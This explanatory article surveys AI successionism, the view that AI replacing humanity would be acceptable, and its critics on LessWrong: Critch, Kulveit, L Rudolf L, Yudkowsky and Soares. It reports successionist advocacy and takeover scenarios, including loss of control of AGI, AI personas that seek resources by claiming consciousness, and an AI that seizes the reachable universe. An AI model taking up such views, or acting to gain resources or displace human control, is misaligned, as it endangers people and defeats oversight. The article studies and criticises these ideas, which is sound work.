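# Arguments against AI successionism on LessWrong: Kulveit, Yudkowsky and others

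## What is successionism, and how many AI researchers hold it?

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. Successionists tend to see advanced AI as humanity's heir, and think a future of machines could be worth as much as a human future, or more. The idea is decades old, but it got a name and a body of criticism only in the 2020s, when AI was improving fast and some of the people building it spoke openly about it replacing humanity.

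Much of that criticism appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its sister site, the Alignment Forum, publishes more technical research on alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals and values its makers, or people in general, intend.

### Critch's definition and forecast

The name comes from Andrew Critch, a mathematician who heads the company Encultured AI and works about a day a week at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In an October 2024 LessWrong post, Critch defined successionism as the acceptance of machines as a successor species replacing humanity. He then limited the term to people who expect the new species to lead to human extinction during our lifetimes and accept that, which excludes people who only expect AI to become a new species. Later writers have mostly dropped the time limit,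 and some have dropped extinction too, which is one reason estimates of how common the view is are hard to compare.

Critch listed six attitudes that can lead a person there. A person may think of AIs as humanity's children, fall in love with one, consider a transhuman future worth the loss of humanity, or believe that humanity deserves to go. The other two attitudes are egoism and short-sightedness, and Critch compared people who have them to tobacco companies and to oil executives who ignore global warming. Such people need no theory about the moral worth of AI, because they only have to want something else more than humanity's survival.

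Critch gave the definition as part of a forecast. He put the chance that humanity survives the development of AI at about 15%, and divided the other 85% into two parts. The first is a 35% chance that humans lose control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly the ability to do any mental work a human can) and go extinct as a result. He put 28 of those 35 percentage points on extinction becoming unavoidable before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040.

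Successionism is relevant to the remaining 50%. In the scenario Critch calls industrial dehumanization, the first AGIs do as their owners tell them. The owners use them to automate mining, materials, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, the industries needed to build and maintain machines. Once those industries can supply one another without human workers or customers, they form a self-sustaining machine economy, and the industries that serve people, such as health care, agriculture and education, decline. Humans gradually cede control of the planet and die out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination of these, most likely between 2040 and 2050. Better technical control of AI would not prevent this, because the machines would be obeying people who do not mind the outcome. He expected 1 to 10% of humans to tolerate the process willingly and gain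 power from it until they too were dead and replaced.

One reader asked whether AI capable of all this would kill everyone sooner by another route. Critch replied that the two parts of the forecast do not overlap. An extinction that begins with loss of control counts toward the 35%, even if automated industry causes the final deaths. The numbers are his personal judgement, and he would like people to change the forecast by acting on it.

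### Who steers, and who is there to experience anything

L Rudolf L, who writes the blog No Set Gauge and posted a series against successionism on LessWrong, divides the view differently. One type is *control successionism*, the view that AIs, not humans, should steer the future. L Rudolf L finds a mild form of it entirely reasonable, because people today can build large institutions only by organizing other people into bureaucracies, and incorruptible AIs might make better institutions possible. The form L Rudolf L finds troubling is the belief that humans fundamentally should not make choices or judgments about the future of the world, or even about their own lives.

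*Experiential successionism* concerns which beings exist to have good or bad experiences. It holds that a world of AIs, with no humans or other organic life, could be as good as ours or better.

A person can hold either of these views without the other. Someone might want AIs to govern a world full of contented humans, while someone else might agree that a universe of happy machines would be good but still fight to keep humans alive and in charge of this one. Neither is a successionist by Critch's definition, since neither accepts human extinction in our lifetimes, but a loosely worded question could count both as successionists.

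### Advocates and neighbours

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent robots in the 1980s as our "mind children", who would inherit the world from us. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by reward), argues that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of fearing it. Daniel Faggella, a market researcher on AI, wants developers to aim for a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that humanity should want it to take over. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) quotes Verdon as saying that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

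Critics often add Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, but the evidence about him is second-hand. Scott Alexander's post *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) quotes a press account in which Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's 2015 birthday celebration for preferring humans to future digital life. Speciesism means giving a being less moral weight only because of its species. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark remembers Page arguing there that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. These accounts deserve less weight than what Faggella and Verdon have published under their own names.

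Even Faggella's place on the list can be disputed. A reader of L Rudolf L's series objected that participants in the worthy-successor discussions ask what kind of process should shape the future and question whether humans must be in charge, but don't presuppose that AIs will replace them. That may be a fair account of the discussions, but it fits poorly with the phrase "worthy successor", and even less well with Faggella's remark, which Futurism repeats, that the eternal seat of moral value "will not be f*cking opposable thumbs".

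Successionism is easy to confuse with transhumanism. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, describes transhumanism as a movement that wants to use technology to radically transform the human organism, with the ultimate goal of becoming "posthuman". Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, writes that transhumanists hope for things such as indefinitely long lives, new senses like echolocation, and mathematical ability to rival John von Neumann's. These benefits would go to humans who have changed themselves, whereas a successionist accepts that someone else will have the future. The two views can overlap, because a transhumanist may be willing to leave behind everyone who cannot or will not change. Critch includes such people in his list as "sacrificial" transhumanists.

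Some people welcome human extinction without wanting a successor. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* distinguishes philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want no creatures like us in the future, from those who want a new posthuman species to take our place.

Predicting that AI will take over also differs from wanting it to. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, helped set off a public panic in September 2026 about the odds that leading AI researchers give to catastrophe. The article cited odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Such a forecast can be a warning. Critch, for example, expects extinction with 85% probability and spends his working life trying to prevent it.

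One position between predicting that AI will replace humanity and approving of it is to accept an AI successor only as a fallback. Nina Panickssery, an AI safety researcher and a persistent critic of successionism, agrees that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor. But she rejects choosing replacement when humanity could have survived. Her reasons are based on a preference for one's own kind.

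### Four claims about numbers

Critch, Panickssery and L Rudolf L have each commented on how many people hold the view, but they are not estimating the same quantity. Their statements differ in whom they describe and in what those people would accept.

| Who makes the claim | About whom | What those people would accept | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, estimate for the present | AI developers | Causing human extinction in the service of other goals | More than 1%, perhaps 10% |
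| Critch, forecast | All humans | An economy that stops serving people, up to their own replacement | 1 to 10% |
| Panickssery | The AI safety and alignment community | Replacement by a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI | "A large fraction" |
| L Rudolf L | Successionists in general, with Silicon Valley in view | That humanity should not continue existing | Few, but growing in influence |

Panickssery's claim is conditional on successful alignment. One person who replied to her argued that an aligned AI would replace humanity only if that were the right thing to do, which they thought very unlikely because an AI improving the world would start from one that already has humans in it. This person could consistently accept Panickssery's proposition and reject Critch's. In a hypothetical group of a hundred safety researchers, forty might accept replacement by a perfectly aligned AI, on the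 understanding that it will probably never come up, while three might accept extinction in the next few decades for the sake of some other goal. "A large fraction" and "more than 1%" would then both be true, and so would "few" if it referred to the three.

Her evidence is an impression, and it may overstate how common successionism is. She says she often argues passionately against the view, so she must hear from many people who disagree with her. The replies to her post were mixed. One person could not imagine being content with the extinction of the humans now alive under any circumstances. Another would consider the idea only after meeting a proposed successor and finding that it sparked the kind of joy that a child at play does.

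Critch draws on a broader base, conversations with hundreds of colleagues. He wrote that many of them told him humanity probably does not deserve to survive and should be replaced by AI. If "hundreds" means 300, then 1% is three people and 10% is thirty. Even if Critch had picked the 300 at random from all AI developers and asked each the same question, three people agreeing would be consistent with a true share of about 0.2% to 3%, and thirty with a share of about 7% to 14%.

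A larger problem is that Critch's sample was not random. It consists of people he happens to meet as a well-known writer on extinction risk, many of them presumably around Berkeley, and successionism comes up more in that company than it would among engineers in Shenzhen or Bangalore. Successionists may seek him out because he will take a taboo opinion seriously, which would raise his estimate, or keep quiet because he works to prevent extinction, which would lower it. A remark at a party that humanity deserves extinction is also not always a considered belief; one commenter on Panickssery's post suspected that most self-described successionists were trolling. Critch's report is good evidence that successionists exist in the field and that he did not have to search hard for them, but his estimate of their share of AI developers could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

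Other estimates are also imprecise and give no figures. Truthdig calls the wish for posthuman replacement "fairly widespread within Silicon Valley". In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit attributes the idea's spread to the pressure on people in AI to see their work as good, but he counts successionism among the less common ways of relieving that pressure.

### What the surveys measured

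A large poll of AI researchers exists, but it doesn't show how many of them are successionists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in 2023 to AI Impacts, a project that surveys the field about its expectations. The answers are now three years old, but the bigger problem is that AI Impacts asked how likely various outcomes were. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may regard it as the worst thing that could ever happen, or may not much mind it.

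Figures from the project's 2022 survey are easy to misread. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction from AI in general, and a 10% chance when the question specified a failure to control AI. (Different people received the two questions, which may be why the narrower danger got the higher probability.) AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns that a similar figure from the same survey, a median of 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes, does not mean that 5% of researchers expect such an outcome. These medians also don't measure how many researchers would welcome one.

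Some researchers doubt that the questions measure even expectations well. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism. Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, answered that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should measure this. Her defence is reasonable for that purpose, but the survey was not meant to measure whether researchers approve of AI replacing humanity.

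A newer survey, which Tech Brew (2025) covered, came closer to asking researchers what they want. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. Among people working in the AI industry, 25% would let companies train AI on any publicly available material, compared with 20% of the UK public. But someone can want AI quickly and also want it to cure diseases for humans, as most people who want it quickly probably do. A poll on successionism would need to ask separately whether respondents would accept the extinction of people now living, whether they would accept a slow and voluntary handover, and whether their answers depend on the AI being aligned.

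A more precise-looking figure appears in an Astral Codex Ten comment thread about the quarrel between Musk and Page, where a reader asked whether others were also angry at "the 5-10% of people in AI development" who find it acceptable for AGI to supplant us. The commenter gave no source. The range overlaps with Critch's and matches the two medians from 2022. If it came from those medians, someone mistook a probability for a share of people. Neither resemblance shows where the figure came from, and without a source it adds nothing to Critch's estimate.

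### The Worthy Successor symposium

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Sigal Samuel's reporting for Vox on an invitation-only symposium about the worthy successor, which Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Samuel attended on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers when quoting. Attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape US government policy on AI. In a talk that drew loud applause, Faggella dismissed the wish to keep humanity in its present form as silly. He compared consciousness to a flame that humanity carries for now, and asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry it if AI can spread it further.

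Over drinks afterwards with a couple of dozen attendees, Samuel heard more varied views. Not everyone accepted the label "AI successionist". Some were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going, while others wanted descendants that would leave humanity behind. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution and ours, though only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher at one of the major AI companies said it would be okay if no humans survived, because the AIs had been trained on human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

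That researcher comes close to Critch's definition and works where Critch said such people work, but he is only one person. Attending the meeting did not make someone a successionist either, since people could come out of curiosity. Samuel herself was on the guest list, as was Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who told the meeting that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella, the organiser, joked in reply that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", so he clearly did not think that most people elsewhere shared his view.

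Samuel nevertheless judges that the view is not fringe and is becoming highly influential, and L Rudolf L has the same impression. Part of her evidence is e/acc's standing among technology leaders. The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints"; Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company; and Sam Altman of OpenAI told Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". These examples show sympathy for speed, though Altman's remark reads as a boast between rivals, and none of them amounts to saying that it would be acceptable for humanity to disappear.

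If Critch's forecast is right, influence matters more than numbers, because his mechanism needs only a minority whom the machine economy makes steadily richer and more powerful while everyone else fails to stop it. A reader of his post doubted that this would be enough, pointing out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power. The reader thought political will to prevent extinction would probably be easier to find than agreement that it was coming or agreement on which policies would prevent it.

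## Why does Jan Kulveit think successionist ideas spread?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks successionism spreads because it comforts people who would otherwise be distressed by AI progress. He gave this explanation in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an October 2025 LessWrong post. Kulveit considers successionist ideologies "both false and dangerous", but for most of the post he puts their truth aside and asks why they might catch on even if the arguments for them were bad.

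### How a comforting idea spreads

Memetics is the study of ideas as things that copy, vary and compete. Kulveit's usual example is Black Forest cake, from a later post, *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. Cooks change the recipe and pass on some versions more often than others. A version may do well because it tastes better, is easier to teach or, since Instagram, looks good in a photograph. An ideology is a memeplex, a larger unit made up of ideas that spread together and support one another.

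Some ideas spread because they are useful, and some religions spread because they teach believers to convert others. Kulveit concentrates on ideas that relieve a tension between things people already believe. He explains this tension with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors. An idea can reduce errors by improving the predictions (this type of dark cloud means rain) or by showing people how to change their surroundings (hit the rock here and it will break). Errors can also arise inside the mind, when two beliefs lead to opposite expectations. This is called cognitive dissonance, and people usually feel it as discomfort.

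A commenter asked whether the standard theory covers conflicts between beliefs. Kulveit replied that it does, because it describes the brain as a stack of layers, most of which predict the contents of another layer rather than raw sensation. If two higher layers make contradictory predictions about the same lower layer, and the person cannot simply drop one of them, an error remains.

Suppose a man thinks of himself as kind but was cruel to his brother last week. He can apologise, or he can decide that his brother deserved it. Blaming his brother ends the discomfort even if the blame is unfair. Kulveit's account depends on this. If thousands of people have the same conflict, a story that settles it will appeal to many of them, and they will repeat it whether or not it is true.

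Kulveit describes cultural evolution as a search for such stories, though nobody has to search deliberately. People combine ideas they have heard and share the result, and only a few of these combinations spread. In *The dynamics of cultural systems*, Jansson (2026) similarly models cultural learning as a search for coherence, in which people filter, transform and recombine what they take in to fit what they have already learned. This is independent academic support for the general mechanism, but not for applying it to successionism.

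### Five tensions and one story

Kulveit identifies five tensions around AI, the most acute of which affects the people building it. Like almost everyone, they want to see themselves as heroes, yet they build AI even though most of them know the basic argument for expecting catastrophe. According to that argument, humans would struggle to stay in control of much more powerful minds, and the future would probably not reflect human values by default.

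The other four can affect anyone who follows the subject. People grieve in advance for human skill and achievement, which AI may make irrelevant. Extinction is dreadful to think about, so they have a motive to believe that it will not happen or would not be so bad. They also want to be on the winning side of history, which makes it hard to resist something that looks inevitable. A few centuries of experience have also taught people that technology improves life, which conflicts with warnings that AI could end it.

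To settle all this, people who work on AI need a story in which they are heroes, they are on the right side of history and the future will be good. Several stories come close without involving the replacement of humanity. An engineer can say that it is better for the good guys to build AGI, that safety researchers need to be close to AI development, or that the risk is not that high. Successionism is a rarer answer, but it has one advantage over the claim that the risk is low. Evidence of danger does not weaken it, because someone who already thinks replacement would be good can calmly accept a high probability of it.

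### The older ideas it draws on

Kulveit expects people to assemble successionism from ideas already in circulation, which he sorts into four groups by their function. Some make the loss of humanity seem less bad. He quotes a tweet in which Faggella called "dumb apes forever" a "dumbass ending for earth life". Others raise the moral standing of AI. The charge of speciesism does this by likening a preference for humans to racism. Many people in Western countries grew up with civil-rights leaders as their heroes, so they are quick to see such a preference as bigotry.

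Claims of inevitability make replacement look like destiny rather than defeat. Kulveit's example is *The future of AI is already written*, in which Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to begin it. The last source of successionist ideas is the celebration of power, which Kulveit associates with Nietzsche and the Italian fascists. He cites Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which paraphrases Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who wrote the *Manifesto of Futurism* and co-wrote the Fascist one. Kulveit thinks popular culture has turned fascists into such cartoonish villains that people no longer recognise their ideas in modern language.

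Kulveit's Andreessen example doesn't fit his argument well, because Andreessen says in the quoted passage that humans will always be the masters of technology, which is close to the opposite of successionism. The quote shows that admiration for conquerors exists in Silicon Valley, but that admiration would support successionism only if people saw AI as the conqueror.

### One engineer

For example, an engineer might train AI agents at a large company and think there is a 10% chance that systems like hers will eventually kill everyone, while also thinking of herself as a good person. Most days she does not have both thoughts at once, but when her sister asks whether the work is safe, she cannot find an answer she likes.

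She could quit, but she would lose her salary, most of her friends and work she loves. For a while she tells herself that careful people should build AI before careless people do, but this becomes harder to believe when her company cuts its safety tests short to meet a launch date. At a party, someone says that AIs are humanity's children and that no parent expects to live forever. She feels better at once. She can now see herself as a kind of mother and her work as part of a story much larger than her company, and the 10% seems sad but natural. She has not asked whether her systems can experience anything, or whether the people who would die have agreed to it.

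The next week she repeats the idea at lunch. A colleague winces at the part about everyone dying, so she leaves it out the next time. Another colleague likes the idea and adds something he has read about the universe favouring intelligence. After a few dozen conversations, without anyone lying or designing it, the version people in the office repeat is the one they find easiest to say and most pleasant to hear.

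### AIs as carriers

People might also hear the idea from a chatbot. Users can give a chatbot a persona, a character with its own manner and opinions, and Kulveit thinks personas now help spread beliefs. Where nobody moderates them, the personas that last are those that get people to give them time and resources, and claiming to be conscious or seeming to need protection helps them do this. He mentions "spiral" personas, which often talk about a partnership of humans and AIs and offer grand theories of history. AI companies push the other way because they want their products to appear harmless, and they often instruct chatbots to deny being conscious. Kulveit placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, somewhere in between. He thinks the result is mostly a soft version of successionism, which is more about partnership and AI rights than replacement, and he calls the overall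 effect unclear.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) had already argued that even incremental AI progress could weaken human influence over the economy, the state and culture. In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit explains why he thinks culture could become dangerous. His example is Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman who prophesied in 1856 that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, about 40,000 people starved, and the belief died out with the community it destroyed.

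Kulveit thinks this limit has applied to all human culture, since an idea that kills everyone who holds it cannot last. It would not apply to ideas that spread mainly between AIs, just as a virus that lives mainly in one species can be arbitrarily deadly to another. When a reader asked for concrete examples, Kulveit's examples included people coming to believe that AIs are our rightful successors and giving them resources. He expects that losing power in this way would "probably feel fine", because the culture would include an explanation of why it was moral progress.

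One commenter replied that this argument proves too much, since most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa people to spread, yet more than nine million Xhosa are alive today. Another asked why ideas that no longer depend on humans would be hostile to them rather than indifferent. These are good reasons not to expect most ideas carried by AIs to be deadly, but if one were, killing people would still not stop it from spreading.

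### Kulveit's defences

Kulveit hopes that knowing how successionist ideas spread will make people slightly more resistant to them. He suggests pausing before accepting a surprisingly elegant answer to the tension around AI, especially one that casts the person accepting it as enlightened or heroic. He also suggests ways of living with the tension, such as spending time in nature, sitting with the feeling, or considering whether some of it comes from an unrelated anxiety.

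He also wants better pro-human ideologies, and warns against two weak foundations for them. One is denying what AI can do, which will fail as AI improves. Anyone who based the case for humanity on what AI could not do in October 2025 has probably had to revise it since. The other is flatly denying that AIs could ever deserve moral consideration. Kulveit thinks this is unsound and that AIs arguing on their own behalf will undermine it. He puts his own moral arguments against replacement in an appendix.

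One reader condensed that appendix into slogans, including "Let our children decide AI" and "You can't take AI replacement back", then felt bad about making ammunition. Another replied that humanity would have to fight to survive and would need good ammunition to do it.

### What commenters objected to

The word "ammunition" came up because of a comment by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Ngo agreed that memetic forces are powerful and underrated, but he downvoted the post. He thought it was bad form to explain opponents' views psychologically before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three posts: first a neutral one on how memeplexes work, then one refuting successionism, then one on why it spreads. He also thought someone could write a very similar post about AI safety, and that Kulveit had in effect given the AI safety camp a new weapon against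 its enemies.

Other comments show how easily such a post could be written. One mentions the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that worrying about AI appeals to people partly because it makes them feel they have secret, high-stakes insight. The LessWrong moderator who wrote the notice recommending Kulveit's post wondered whether believing doom is very likely is itself the comfortable belief, because further bad news would then hardly hurt and no one would have to feel that their own failure made the difference.

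Kulveit answered that he has similar concerns about the "doom memeplex" and many notes on it, but had thought it the less neglected subject on LessWrong. He said he used a case study because readers get confused when he explains memetics in the abstract, but conceded that he could have used several. He added that explaining the memetics of an ideology tends to weaken it "almost no matter what the ideology is". That remark supports Ngo's position more than Kulveit's, because a technique that weakens almost any ideology would also weaken true ones. A reader could therefore find successionism less attractive after reading the post without having learned that it is wrong.

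Several commenters made the related point that explaining why people hold a belief does not refute it. One argued that most thoughtful successionists reach their view by reasoning about value, consciousness and the long-run future, and that if being comforting were enough to discredit a belief, hardly any belief would be credible. Another complained that most people interested in memetics want a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong, and so never make predictions that could fail.

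Kulveit replied that he does not think most ideas spread by relieving dissonance. Successionism puzzles him because it lacks the usual advantages. It does not help people predict what they will observe, manipulate the physical world or coordinate with one another, and ingredients such as misanthropy are not attractive enough to explain its spread. He does not accept that it spreads because it is true or convincing. He argues that ethics and long-range forecasting are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and they tend to pick reasons that fit what they already believe. He adds that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses, and that competent philosophers who look at the arguments see clear mistakes.

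Kulveit gives no survey of philosophers, and this part of his reply depends on the arguments being bad, which the memetic explanation cannot show. The explanation does affect how much weight to give other people's opinions. If the engineer's colleagues would have adopted successionism whether or not it was true, the number of clever people in her office who believe it is not evidence for it. But if one of them argues that AIs will live better lives than ours, someone still has to answer that argument.

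One commenter did offer an argument, noting that they did not work in AI and so lacked the temptations Kulveit describes. They wrote that humans will probably discover easy ways to destroy themselves with or without AI, but a powerful AI could at least protect itself, so building one makes it more likely that some intelligence survives. Kulveit could still find a motive here, since dread of extinction is one of his five tensions and people outside AI companies can feel it too, but finding one would not show where the argument goes wrong.

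Another commenter thought Kulveit was assuming that other people's minds work like his own. In the commenter's view, most successionists never felt fear or sadness about AI, because their faith in progress kept them from seriously considering the downsides. If so, they had no tension to relieve, and Kulveit's mechanism does not explain why they became successionists. They could still have picked up the idea from people like the engineer, but for some other reason.

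The moderator also wondered how much of the post's value would remain if Kulveit dropped the memetics and wrote only about motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one would like to be true. The moderator guessed that some of it would, but not all. People want to be heroes, so the conflict may be between a prediction and a desire instead of between two predictions. That seems right about the engineer at the party. But motivated reasoning alone does not explain why an idea that suited her so well was already circulating, or why it lost its unpleasant parts as her colleagues repeated it. Memetics is supposed to explain those things, but Kulveit offers little evidence for them. He quotes successionists but does not trace how any idea changes as it passes from person to person.

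### L Rudolf L's cultural explanation

L Rudolf L also thinks successionism fills an unmet need, but finds that need in the culture of San Francisco and of science. In San Francisco, people see drug addiction and excrement on the pavement, and then a driverless car drives past. Someone who generalises from this may conclude that humans are so fallen that they need replacing.

Another influence is a habit of trusting procedure over judgement. People accept "I followed the protocol" as an excuse, but not "I trusted my friend Bob". L Rudolf L expects people with this habit to end up doing whatever an AI tells them, because then nobody is to blame. This explains control successionism better than experiential successionism, since someone who wants to avoid blame has no particular reason to want humans gone.

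L Rudolf L thinks the deepest source of successionism is a reverence for mathematics, and calls this neo-Pythagoreanism after the ancient cult that saw the world as fundamentally mathematical. A gifted child discovers a world of logic that is cleaner than the human one, wins praise for exploring it, and learns that it gives real power over the physical world. The child may grow up to assume that everything good has a purer form outside human life. L Rudolf L admits to feeling this attraction. Like Kulveit, L Rudolf L also thinks successionism draws on the expanding moral circle, the long history of extending moral concern to people and animals once excluded from it.

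None of these influences requires anyone to feel guilty or afraid, so L Rudolf L can explain the cheerful successionists whom Kulveit's critic described. The part about San Francisco is the weakest, because Moravec worked in Pittsburgh and Sutton made his career largely in Alberta. The city may help the idea spread, but it did not produce it. Reverence for mathematics fits both men better. L Rudolf L also says outright that having a cultural history does not discredit an idea, a point Kulveit's critics wished he had made more prominently.

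### What would count against Kulveit

Kulveit's clearest prediction is that the pressure grows as AGI gets nearer, and that it is stronger for people with closer social ties to those building it. Existing estimates of how many people are successionists cannot be used to test this, because none compares people by how closely they are connected to AI development.

A survey that found more successionists inside AI companies would not be enough to confirm Kulveit's explanation. People who already like the idea may be more likely to take jobs there, and anyone who works there hears more talk of every kind about AI. A better test would ask people for their views before they joined a company and again two years later. Kulveit should expect successionism to grow most among those who joined believing that AI was dangerous, since their work conflicts most with their beliefs. If it grew just as much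 among people who had never worried, or if nearly all the successionists had held the view before they joined, that would be strong evidence against his explanation.

Kulveit should also expect flattering versions of successionism to spread more than bleak ones. The belief that humanity deserves to disappear offers no hero and no happy ending, so it should spread less than talk of AIs as our children or of cosmic destiny. If it spread just as well among AI developers, relief from tension could not be the main reason successionist ideas spread.

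Kulveit's and L Rudolf L's accounts also differ on who is most at risk of adopting successionist ideas. An AI engineer in London with no special love of mathematics has the tensions Kulveit describes but few of the influences L Rudolf L describes, while a pure mathematician in San Francisco who ignores AI has the influences but few of the tensions. A large enough survey of both groups would support one explanation over the other.

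## Why does Yudkowsky object to replacement if he does not insist on human biology?

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to replacement because he expects that AIs that took over would create a future with almost nothing good in it, even by the standards of someone who does not favor humans over other species. Panickssery, by contrast, argues from a preference for one's own kind. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe the danger in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" is superintelligence, an AI much more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks.

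In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of their book's online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares concede a good deal to successionists. They think humanity should build superintelligence someday, and they endorse creating minds that surpass us. They care about the welfare of any mind, including one that runs on transistors and has values nothing like ours. They would consider a civilisation stuck forever with the values of 21st-century humans dystopian. But they oppose rushing to build superintelligence now, when nobody understands how to make one that would want a good future.

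### Three objections to replacement

Yudkowsky and Soares have three main objections, and a person could accept any one of them without the others. One is that wiping out humanity would be a tragedy, whatever came afterwards. They think killing everyone who stands in the way of your vision of the future is how a supervillain behaves. They are responding to people like Sutton, whom they quote asking "is it so bad?" about a takeover in which AIs kill us all. This objection doesn't depend on any prediction about what the AIs would be like, but it doesn't apply to a slow, voluntary handover in which nobody is killed.

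Yudkowsky and Soares also think a superintelligence might not be conscious. If it were not, experiential successionism would fail by its own standard, because a world with only AIs in it would contain no experiences. This possibility makes replacement risky, but they do not claim that a superintelligence would lack consciousness.

Their remaining objection applies even to a conscious AI, which they think would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds, since most possible minds do not value variety or the welfare of others. Such an AI would use its head start to take the resources within reach, and no other civilisation could then arise there. They call this a cosmic paradox of tolerance, because someone who hopes for many strange civilisations cannot give absolute power to a mind that would prevent them.

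Soares illustrates this with a parable about an engineer who is glad to hear that an AI's goals will probably be complex, because he values complexity. The AI then burns every human for fuel, tears apart distant stars along with the young alien civilisations around them, and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are very complex, since no two puppets say the same thing, but nobody is watching and the AI feels nothing. The engineer gets the complexity he asked for, but in a form he would not have wanted. Someone who asks only for "intelligence" to continue could be disappointed in the same way.

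### The fragility of value

These objections build on Yudkowsky's older argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it inherit human morals in detail. He does not require the people of the future to resemble us. He says that if things go right, the future will contain strange beings who pursue pleasures he could not empathise with and trade goods he could not picture.

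Yudkowsky thinks some human values combine more like numbers multiplied together than numbers added up, so that a single zero makes the total zero. If an AI had nine of ten human values and the missing one was of this kind, the future it made might have no value, rather than being nine tenths as good as the best one. He thinks this is true of more than one human value, but not of all of them.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. Suppose an AI shares all our values except our dislike of repetition, and concludes that the best possible experience is a certain hour of music heard by a certain kind of happy listener. A human would want something different for the next hour, but the AI has no reason to change, because anything different would score lower. It therefore fills all the space it can reach with copies of that hour and repeats them forever. The listeners are conscious and happy,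 and the music is superb, but he thinks nearly everything worth having has been lost.

He gives two other cases. An AI might value the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, and create minds that feel they have made a discovery or helped a friend when they have done neither. Or it might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky said consciousness still confused him and he did not know whether this was possible. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. None of these requires a human body, and Yudkowsky says we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three.

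One reader of the 2009 post said they did not share his intuition about the repeated hour. Nobody in that future is bored, and each listener enjoys the music as much as the first one did, so someone who thinks a world's goodness is just the sum of its happy moments should be delighted with it. The example persuades only people who think variety matters even when nobody misses it, though that is probably most people.

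The economist Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that we call the result lucky because we judge it by the values evolution gave us. That is consistent, but it means his argument can only move people who already want something like the future he wants. It would not move a person who was content with paperclips. (Yudkowsky's stock example of a ruined future is one in which an AI has turned everything into paperclips.)

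A more serious objection came from another reader, who agreed that an AI relentlessly pursuing a slightly wrong goal would make the universe dull, but pointed out that it could do so only if it gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. If many AIs with different goals had to compete and bargain, no single error would be copied everywhere. Competition might also destroy valuable things, but one AI's lack of boredom would no longer determine what happens in every galaxy.

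### Why intelligence might not bring curiosity or kindness

A successionist could agree that boredom and sympathy matter but expect any sufficiently intelligent being to have them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also from the book's online resources. They agree that any capable mind must investigate things it does not understand. Humans do this because they enjoy it, but an AI could learn what it needs to know without enjoying it, by estimating how useful a piece of information is likely to be. It could learn from experience that strange squawking in the bathroom is always worth checking, and that a discoloured patch of ground is worth checking only when that takes little effort.

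They treat boredom the same way. A mind that never tried anything new would miss better options, so it has to divide its time between exploring and using the best option it has found. Their example is a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to use. It might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe without repeating any. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake and eat that forever. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it would not care.

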